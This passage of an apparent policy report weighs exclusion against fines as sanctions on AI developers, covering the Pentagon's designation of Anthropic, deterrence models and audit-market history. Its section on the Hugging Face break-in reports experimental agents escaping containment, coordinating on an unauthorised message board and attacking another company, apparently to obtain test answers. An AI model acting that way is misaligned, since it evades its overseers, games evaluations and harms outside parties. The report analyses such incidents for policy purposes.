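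He was particularly worried by an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports in the court record connected this to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

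In California, the government did not rebut Anthropic's technical evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a version of Claude once the department has installed it. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and was arguing instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

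Testing would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but it might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. Those circumstances could matter most in a war, so the department's concern had some basis. However, the same concern could apply to any developer's model. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, and the only difference it identified was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

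### The California ruling

On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Lin relied largely on the government's own statements to establish the motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for distrusting it.

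The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic high security clearances, and the private negotiations had been polite. The government had also said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, which suggested to her that accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic.

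US courts usually give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its own contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because the measures went far beyond ending a contract and were meant to make a public example of Anthropic. An agency that excludes a firm to deter others, rather than to protect itself, acts more like a regulator than a customer, and on Lin's approach it gets less latitude if the firm has also criticised it.

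Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. It had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. Urgency can excuse skipping those steps, but Lin saw none, since the department controlled when any new version of Claude went into use. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, in favor of Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company. That decision requires an agency to share its unclassified evidence with a company and hear its response before designating it, unless the agency can show a specific need for speed.

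The section 3252 designation also did not meet the statute's requirements. Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" as covering hidden attacks by hostile parties, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. One such measure was switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The department's regulations also required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

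The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also said the department could choose a different supplier at any time.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both had seemed receptive to the government at the hearing in May, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

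Their central point was that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks the company wants to prevent. Such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing work government users had asked for, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense, to arrange or control something skilfully, so the department did not have to prove hostile intent. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

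Anthropic's inability to access installed models did not change the majority's view, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each one through training. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority also thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over milder measures, such as a slow and costly inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority did not decide whether Hegseth had been right to skip advance notice, because it thought any mistake had done no harm. The department sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The judges reasoned that an earlier chance to respond would not have helped, since the company had made its case and lost. They rejected the due process claim because they thought the department had needed to move quickly and had heard Anthropic afterwards.

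They also rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation was protected speech, but in their view the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department dislikes. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and risking a designation.

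### Where the rulings conflict

The two decisions interpret the statutes in compatible ways. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which defines risk more narrowly. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the rest of the government may buy Claude and defence contractors may deal with Anthropic privately.

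The courts disagreed about why the government acted, although Michael's assessment was central to both cases. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and his only condition was acceptance of the clause, which gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's view. But the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Michael counted the publicity as part of the risk, which gives some support to Lin's. A contract dispute also does not explain the ban on private business with Anthropic, which was at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit's.

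The majority's reasoning on notice seems weaker. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final, and he also decided whether to reconsider it in June, so his refusal is little evidence of what a fair hearing in advance would have achieved. The National Academies dispute raises the same problem of prejudgment. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic also complained that the government had been slow to tell it about the June decision.

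### Outside arguments and the petition for rehearing

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government. The imbalance was partly because trade associations for government contractors feared similar treatment and so had an interest in filing. Anthropic's other supporters included retired military officers, civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

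Defenders of the designation cite the needs of the armed forces. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, emphasised that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and nobody in the litigation disputed that the department could do so. It justifies the designation less fully, because the designation also removes Claude from contractors' work for the department and labels Anthropic a security risk. The government argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael had not given this as a reason, and that normal debarment rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

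Several commentators criticised the use of a security law in what began as a contract dispute. The law blog Notice & Comment observed that the department had invoked a rarely used statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association, warned that the ruling could turn the law into a means of coercing suppliers. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the majority's reliance on a dictionary. Before the appeal ruling, *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) had urged courts to separate genuine national-security judgments from pretexts.

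The majority's interpretation has mixed consequences for AI safety. It would help an agency exclude a careless developer, because the agency would not have to prove bad intent. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a company could meet the definition of a supply chain risk by installing the safeguards that a safety regulator wanted. The law also protects only the government's own technology, so it would not cover a model that endangered the public without threatening government systems.

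On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

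The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The court does not appear to have announced a decision since, so the section 4713 designation remains in place.

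### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The best evidence of commercial harm is Anthropic's own sworn statements. The government did not rebut them, but the company wrote them to win an injunction. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the FDA, which has no military role. Trade associations separately told the California court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

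Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, which is 5% of even a $2 billion loss. Most of the loss would have to come from other customers, so the ban on private dealings, which had no legal basis, may have been the most damaging part of the threat.

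The forecast was never tested, because Lin blocked the ban within a month. The government cited news of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as proof that the stigma was harmless. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. However, the growth suggests that the section 4713 designation, which she had not blocked, did much less damage by itself.

The department meanwhile reduced its dependence on Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers' models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

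Officials nevertheless remained interested in Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Mythos. She took this as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. Officials might instead have believed the risk was real but judged Mythos valuable enough to justify it, though the government offered no evidence of this.

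### Whether the threat changed anyone's terms

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before Hegseth set his deadline, but kept the remaining two afterwards. It told the court that abandoning them would "contradict our deeply held values". The deterrence condition measures a firm's gain from disobedience in money, but a firm that refuses on principle may accept a loss that would make a purely commercial firm comply. Anthropic may also have expected the courts to undo the broadest measures, as Lin soon did.

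The effect on other developers is harder to determine. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. He was criticising a rival during a dispute, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if that is true, they had no comparable limits to give up.

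Hegseth's January instruction also required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and it came before he threatened anyone with designation. Developers that accepted the clause may simply have wanted the work. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June went further and required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on.

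## Whether exclusion deters better than fines

Authorities imposed both a fine and an exclusion in five of the seven cases described so far, which allows a rough comparison. In the table, ChatGPT in Italy represents the national blocks and Cruise represents California's permit system.

| Case | Violation | Fine | Exclusion | Time to act | Cost of exclusion to the firm or person | Change in conduct | Did the exclusion hold? |
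|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Fatal blowout and oil spill | $4 billion in criminal payments | 16-month suspension from federal contracts | 31 months after the blowout | Unknown, probably far less than the fine | Five years of supervised reform; effect on safety unclear | Yes, until BP settled |
| SNC-Lavalin | Alleged bribery schemes and false bids | None from the World Bank | Ten-year debarment, lifted after eight | One unit suspended during the investigation | About 1% of revenue a year | New compliance staff and controls | Yes, for the minimum term |
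| Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell | Fraudulent trial records | $1.48 million in fines and restitution, plus prison | Disqualification, then permanent debarment | 67 months after the FDA's inspection | Her career in drug research | Unknown | Yes |
| ZTE | Illegal exports, then false statements | $892 million, then $1 billion more | Seven-year ban on American supplies | 33 days after notice | Roughly $500 million to $700 million | New management; uneven compliance afterwards | No, lifted after 89 days |
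| Cruise | Incomplete account of a collision, unsafe cars | About $2.1 million | Suspension of driverless permits | 22 days after the collision | Long delay before the business closed | Recall and new leadership | Yes, for at least eight months |
| ChatGPT | Data breach, doubts about use of personal data | €15 million, later annulled | Four-week block in Italy | 10 days after the breach | A month of Italian business | Clearer notices and an age question | Yes, until OpenAI made changes |
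| Anthropic | None; it refused a contract term | None | Supply chain risk designation | A week after the threat | A contract worth up to $100 million a year; wider losses disputed | Kept both limits on use | Partly; a court blocked one of two designations |

Exclusion did not always cost companies more than fines. It probably cost BP and ZTE less, whereas Cruise's fines were trivial compared with the delay to its business. Officials excluded companies fastest when they already controlled a permit, had agreed the terms of a ban in advance, or could order an immediate halt under privacy law.

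The last column is also less clear-cut than it looks, because officials in the same government can disagree about whether a firm is out of favour. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had indicated Anthropic and President Trump were "in tune". But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official behind the risk assessment, said the designation still stood.

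### What seven chosen cases cannot show

The seven cases are in the table because an exclusion was imposed and the press or the courts took notice. When the threat of exclusion works, a firm runs its safety test and there is no case to study. The same is true of fines, so the table leaves out the cases where either sanction deterred a firm.

The evidence from these cases also covers only how the punished firm behaved afterwards, while deterrence is mainly meant to influence other firms. BP's new auditor, for example, is not evidence of how other oil companies responded to BP's suspension. Most of these firms also faced several authorities at once, so even the change in their own conduct has more than one possible cause. ZTE is the closest to a fair comparison between exclusion and fines, but it paid another $1 billion to end its ban.

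To test this properly, a regulator would have to fine some firms, exclude similar firms for similar violations, and then track how their competitors behave. There are too few frontier developers for that, and the regulator would have trouble justifying the unequal treatment. Mathematical models and research from other industries have to partly substitute for such a test.

### Large contractors lose less

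The most relevant data come from American defence procurement. *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) studied how defence contractors' share prices moved when prosecutors indicted them for fraud or the government suspended them. It compares each share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements, and treats the difference as investors' estimate of the damage.

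On average the shares fell, so investors expected the penalties to hurt. But the fall was significantly smaller for the 100 largest defence contractors than for the rest, and only the smaller contractors later lost government revenue. This fits the idea that influential contractors receive lighter penalties. They may do so because the military cannot buy a particular aircraft from anyone else, or because they have friends in Congress, but share prices don't show which explanation is right.

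For AI, the finding suggests that S, the cost of the sanction, is smaller for an important supplier than the rules imply. A frontier developer whose model runs on classified systems is in much the same position as a large aircraft maker. But importance does not always protect a supplier. The Department of War excluded Anthropic while it was using Claude in classified work, although it gave itself six months to switch.

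In Auriol and Søreide's model, debarment deters better where competition is weak, and profit margins help to explain why. Suppose a firm in a crowded market wins one in ten tenders for $100 million contracts and makes 5% on each. Being shut out of a tender costs it $500,000 on average. For a firm with little competition that wins half its tenders and makes 20%, the same exclusion costs $10 million, twenty times as much.

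Few companies can supply a frontier model, so competition in AI seems weak enough for debarment to deter. But debarment only deters firms that value future public contracts, and the largest developers may not, because most of their income comes from private customers.

### Slowing an unsafe developer or barring it

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI regulation directly and compares milder and harsher penalties. The model has 50 companies and 50 private regulators licensed by a government. Companies race in pairs for a large prize, which represents the long-term value of being first with a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster by a factor s but runs a risk r of a disaster that would cost it the prize. A regulator catches an unsafe company with probability d.

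The penalty limits a caught company to a fraction φ of the safe speed. If φ is 1, the company must slow to the pace of a safe competitor. If φ is 0.5, it may move at half that pace, and if φ is 0, the regulator bars it from development.

Suppose a company's competitor is safe. If the company is safe too, each has an even chance of the prize. Leaving aside the small cost of safety work, the company will also choose to be safe if

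(1 − r) × (1 − d) × s + d × φ/(1 + φ) < 1/2

The first term is what the company expects to gain if it avoids detection and disaster. It includes the factor s because the company collects the prize sooner. The second term is what the company expects to gain if it is caught, since it can still win after being slowed. The table applies this condition with a 60% risk of disaster and a speed advantage of 1.5, values that Bova and colleagues use in their examples.

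| Penalty for a caught company | φ | Share of the prize it still expects | Detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed to the safe speed | 1 | One half | No rate is high enough |
| Slowed to half the safe speed | 0.5 | One third | About 38% |
| Barred | 0 | None | About 17% |

The first row is the most useful for real policy. A company that only has to return to the safe pace ends up no worse off than if it had been safe all along, so it has no reason not to risk going faster. US contracting officials create much the same incentive when they readmit a firm because it has fixed the fault. A sanction deters only if it leaves the company behind its competitors.

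Barring a company deters violations at less than half the detection rate needed when the penalty is limiting it to half speed. But this advantage depends on how often regulators use the power. If they barred a caught company less than about 44% of the time, limiting every caught company to half speed would deter better.

Bova and colleagues thought it implausible "for all practical purposes" that regulators would completely bar a powerful company. They cited Microsoft, which has faced legal penalties for anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. As a compromise, they preferred slowing the company to half speed, and in their simulations a detection rate of around 60% worked best with that penalty. They would reserve a complete bar for companies that did something truly reckless.

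The study's main finding was about how to pay regulators, which matters for exclusion because even a severe penalty needs someone to detect the violation. If the government pays regulators only for the violations they catch, companies comply whenever a capable regulator is watching. The regulator then earns nothing and stops investing in better tests, and the companies start breaking the rules again. In the simulations, paying regulators steadily and taking the money back when they missed a violation preserved the deterrent.

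The model is not based on real data. It also assumes that companies can see how hard a regulator is trying before they choose how to behave, and that they copy whichever competitors do best. Different risks and speeds would change the percentages in the table but not the ranking of the penalties, because a lower φ always leaves a caught company with less.

### The sanctions in real money

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion, as Fortune reported from a securities filing. Losing its Pentagon agreement, worth at most $100 million a year, would cost Anthropic about 0.15% of its revenue.

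State fines are smaller still. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025.

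The table compares these fines with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover and with two kinds of exclusion, for a developer of Anthropic's size and for one with revenue of $1 billion. It assumes that half of any lost revenue would have been profit and that the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the market that excludes it.

| Sanction | Cost to a developer with $68 billion in revenue | Cost to a developer with $1 billion in revenue |
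|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $3 million |
| EU maximum fine | $2 billion | $30 million |
| Three years without a $100 million-a-year contract | $150 million | $150 million |
| One month out of the market | $570 million | $8 million |
| Four months out of the market | $2.3 billion | $33 million |

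Suppose each developer could release a model a week early by skipping a safety test, and the new model would raise its revenue by 5% that week. The larger developer would gain about $33 million in profit and the smaller one about $480,000. If the chance of being sanctioned is 25%, the sanction must cost the larger developer more than $131 million and the smaller one more than $1.9 million to deter them.

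Neither California's nor New York's fine for a single violation would come close to deterring the larger developer. To deter it, California would have to prove more than 130 violations and win the maximum fine for each. New York's $3 million fine would deter the smaller developer, but it applies only after a first offence. The EU's maximum fine would deter both developers, and so would a month's exclusion from the market.

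Losing the government contract would deter the larger developer by a margin of only $19 million, and would no longer deter it if the chance of being sanctioned fell to 20%. The same contract provides a tenth of the smaller developer's revenue, and losing it would cost that company five times the EU's maximum fine. Debarment is therefore a strong threat to a young company that depends on the government but a weak one to a company with tens of billions in private sales, unless private customers leave too, as Anthropic feared.

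Whether the EU's fine or a market ban costs a firm more doesn't depend on the firm's size, because both costs grow with its revenue. The largest fine the EU could impose, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days of revenue. Under the assumptions in the table, a ban would have to last about 110 days to cost as much, or 44 days if the market provided half of the firm's revenue. Shorter bans, like Italy's block on ChatGPT, cost less than the largest fine.

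But rapid growth makes that fine smaller than it appears. The EU calculates it from the previous financial year's revenue, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of the year, a fine imposed in late 2026 could not exceed about $170 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the current rate. A ban takes away current income, so the loss grows with the company's revenue, even when that revenue rises twelvefold in a year.

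The comparison is reversed for very small firms. The EU's limit on fines never falls below €15 million, which is more than the annual revenue of a start-up that earns €10 million. Such a firm might be unable to pay, but the threat of bankruptcy is hardly weaker than the threat of exclusion.

The assumption about profit is the weakest part of these figures. An exclusion could cost Anthropic more than half of the lost revenue, even though the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and many of those bills would continue if it lost customers.

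### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest case to a real test of whether US authorities would exclude a leading developer. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack when run as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The company believed it had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other.

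METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluators would score them, but Hugging Face concluded that they were after the answers to the test. It also found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

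No person at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so a sanction could deter only the earlier decision to test dangerous models with weak containment and monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres the state's case on that decision. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

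OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on either side's claims.

California filed the suit on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state seeks court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, restitution, surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants.

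The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalty for 80 of them would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about its safety practices, the penalty would be $5 billion. A developer deciding how much to spend on containment could not predict which figure it faced. The profits it would have to surrender are also hard to estimate, because an internal test earns nothing directly.

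The court orders might matter more than the money. An order that stopped OpenAI from running certain tests until it had secured them would be a form of incapacitation, and it would apply inside the company, where a market ban or contract debarment has no effect. But the state needs a judge to grant it. The Attorney General took almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack just to file a lawsuit, whereas the California DMV had restricted Waymo within days.

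No federal agency appears to have publicly considered excluding OpenAI, and the company's position in government improved. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that agencies had gained access to the GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT cleared by FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud products for federal use. One of those models had taken part in the break-in weeks earlier. FedRAMP's director did respond to the break-in, with a general warning to vendors to stay out of government if they were slow to fix security flaws.

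ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described senators' separate demands for information. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". The most drastic request came from a coalition of online safety and consumer groups, which sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

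An agency that wanted to debar OpenAI might find grounds, since the FAR allows debarment for any cause serious enough to cast doubt on a contractor's present responsibility. OpenAI would point to its new safeguards and published reports, the kind of evidence that officials accept. Within the same year, the government excluded Anthropic, which had refused a contract term, and kept expanding its use of models from OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company. Other developers could reasonably conclude that disagreeing with the Pentagon carries a higher risk of exclusion than losing control of a model, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that exclusion will enforce safety.

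### Too blunt to use

OpenAI's experience supports the objection that officials will seldom exclude a major developer, however serious the violation, so the probability of this punishment (p) is close to zero. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk's results and the early end of the ZTE ban also support this objection.

The usual response to officials' reluctance to exclude firms is to make exclusion narrower, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Under the deterrence condition, a ban that costs the firm a tenth as much deters equally well if officials are ten times as likely to impose it. Nobody has measured how much more willing officials are to impose narrower bans, but the Waymo case is somewhat encouraging.

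A blunt penalty can also punish conduct that does more good than harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier version of the racing model. With the same speed advantage of 1.5, skipping precautions benefits society when the risk of disaster is below about 33%, because innovation arrives sooner. Above about 78%, companies choose safety without pressure. A regulator needs to intervene only when the risk is between those two figures, and it seldom knows the risk in advance.

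Their solution is to let companies decide whether to promise safe conduct and to punish only those that break the promise. In the model, this avoids most of the harm from punishing useful risks and still improves safety in the middle range. ZTE's suspended ban worked similarly, because ZTE had agreed to the conditions it then broke. California's law also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework.

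This argument is weaker for frontier AI because the model counts a disaster mainly as a loss to the company that caused it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders to the model, they found that excessive regulation was no longer an important concern once that harm was large enough. If a failed safety test could lead to attacks on hospitals or power grids, a regulator should tolerate far less risk than 33%.

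### Discouraging reports of incidents

A developer that fears exclusion has a reason to hide its accidents. Suppose it has just lost control of a model, and a ban would cost it $1 billion. If it reports the incident, it has a 50% chance of being banned, an expected cost of $500 million. If it stays silent, there is a 25% chance that the incident is discovered, in which case it would certainly be banned. Silence has an expected cost of only $250 million, so the developer keeps quiet.

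Cruise fits this description, as it left the dragging out of its account while its permits were at stake. But companies also have other reasons to stay silent. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. No agency had threatened to exclude OpenAI, so lawsuits and bad publicity may be enough to discourage disclosure. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages, so a legal duty to answer does not guarantee a full account.

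In the example, a regulator can restore the incentive to report by penalizing concealment much more heavily than the incident. If the ban for a hidden incident cost the developer more than $2 billion, silence would cost it more than $500 million on average. Alternatively, the regulator could reduce the chance of a ban after a prompt report to below 25%. That would weaken the deterrent against carelessness, so it works best if the reduction is smaller for developers that ignored earlier warnings.

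Raising the chance of discovery avoids this trade-off. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. A developer that expects its victims to come forward has less to gain from staying silent. This helps least with accidents that stay inside the company, such as when agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, because only employees or inspectors could report them.

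### Harm to customers and staff

Exclusion can harm customers and employees, who usually had no part in the violation. A hospital that has built its records system around one developer's model would have to rebuild and retest the system if a regulator switched the model off. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its workforce after its suspension, and not all of those employees had been involved in briefing officials.

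Fines, like exclusion, hurt people who did nothing wrong. A $2 billion fine comes out of shareholders' returns, wages or the next year's safety budget, and the company may raise its prices. But if a fine would deter equally well and the developer could pay it, the fine is the better choice, because the public receives the money and customers keep the service.

Where no such fine is available, a regulator can reduce the damage by choosing whom the order affects first. US agencies let BP keep its existing leases while denying it new ones. A similar order could keep a developer's current models running for the hospital while barring new releases, provided the current models were not the danger. This would still hurt a company racing its competitors, because customers who wanted a better model would have to buy it elsewhere.

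Some loss to customers is unavoidable, because a market ban hurts the developer financially by making them leave. Bans on individuals, like the FDA's, avoid most of this loss but leave the firm free to continue. Advance notice can also reduce the loss, because customers who know that a developer can lose its licence can keep a second supplier ready. Officials may then be more willing to carry out a threatened ban.

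## Exclusion and market concentration

When a government excludes one of only a few suppliers, customers have fewer alternatives, so the remaining suppliers can charge more or offer worse terms. Officials who foresee this may decide not to exclude any of them. A firm that knows it is too important to exclude then has little to fear from the threat. In their model of debarment, Auriol and Søreide found that when the sanction works, it also reduces competition and makes it easier for the remaining suppliers to collude.

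### Arthur Andersen and the cost of losing an auditor

On 15 June 2002 a Houston jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. According to SEC (2002), Andersen told the US securities regulator that it would stop practising before the agency by 31 August, which ended its business of auditing listed companies. The Spokesman-Review reported that Andersen's clients left and about 28,000 people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

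Andersen's collapse cut the number of large audit firms from five to four. Mergers had already reduced the number from eight in the 1980s. In 2003 the remaining four audited more than 78% of US public companies, according to GAO. In the survey for GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), 82% of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, said they could choose from three auditors at most, and about 60% considered competition insufficient.

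The effect on prices is harder to establish because Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that same summer, which required much more audit work. Evans and Schwartz (2011), in *Was It Market Power or Sarbanes-Oxley?*, tried to separate the two causes using data on the fees of several thousand companies from 2000 to 2006. They compared each company with itself over time and used differences in concentration between industries. They then simulated what fees would have been if Andersen had survived, and if the act had never passed.

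| Year | If Andersen had survived | If the act had never passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Average fees 15% lower | Average fees 8% lower |
| 2006 | Average fee $141,000 higher | Average fees over 30% lower |

Andersen's collapse therefore seems to have raised fees for a year or two, while the act explains most of the longer rise. The claim that the collapse eventually saved clients money is less convincing, because it depends on an estimate that auditors with many clients in an industry charged about 27% less, and on an assumption that no client would have changed auditor if Andersen had survived.

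Evans and Schwartz measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Andersen's collapse raised the index by almost 350 points. In their main estimate for companies with assets above $250 million, a 1% rise in the index goes with a 0.17% rise in fees. If the index started at 2,000, the collapse would have raised those companies' fees by nearly 3%. Researchers at the London School of Economics attributed a similar rise, 2.4%, to the loss of the fifth firm, according to Accountancy Age's *Big four control directly linked to higher audit fees* (2008). BDO Stoy Hayward, a smaller auditor with an interest in the result, paid for that research.

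Clients can be worse off when a firm exits, even if prices hardly change. *Competition in the Audit Market* estimates that the exit of one of the four remaining firms would cost clients $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion because they could no longer hire it, not counting any increase in fees.

### How prosecutors treated KPMG

Prosecutors soon had to decide whether to risk losing another large auditor. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in August 2005 after helping wealthy clients claim more than $11 billion in false tax losses. The Justice Department charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to defer the prosecution if KPMG paid $456 million, cooperated and set up a compliance programme. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, Gonzales (2005) explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national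 economy". According to *CFO*, prosecutors were also wary of leaving companies with one fewer major auditor.

The court later dismissed the criminal charge against KPMG at the prosecutors' request, but 16 former KPMG partners still faced trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. The firm stayed in the market while the former partners risked conviction.

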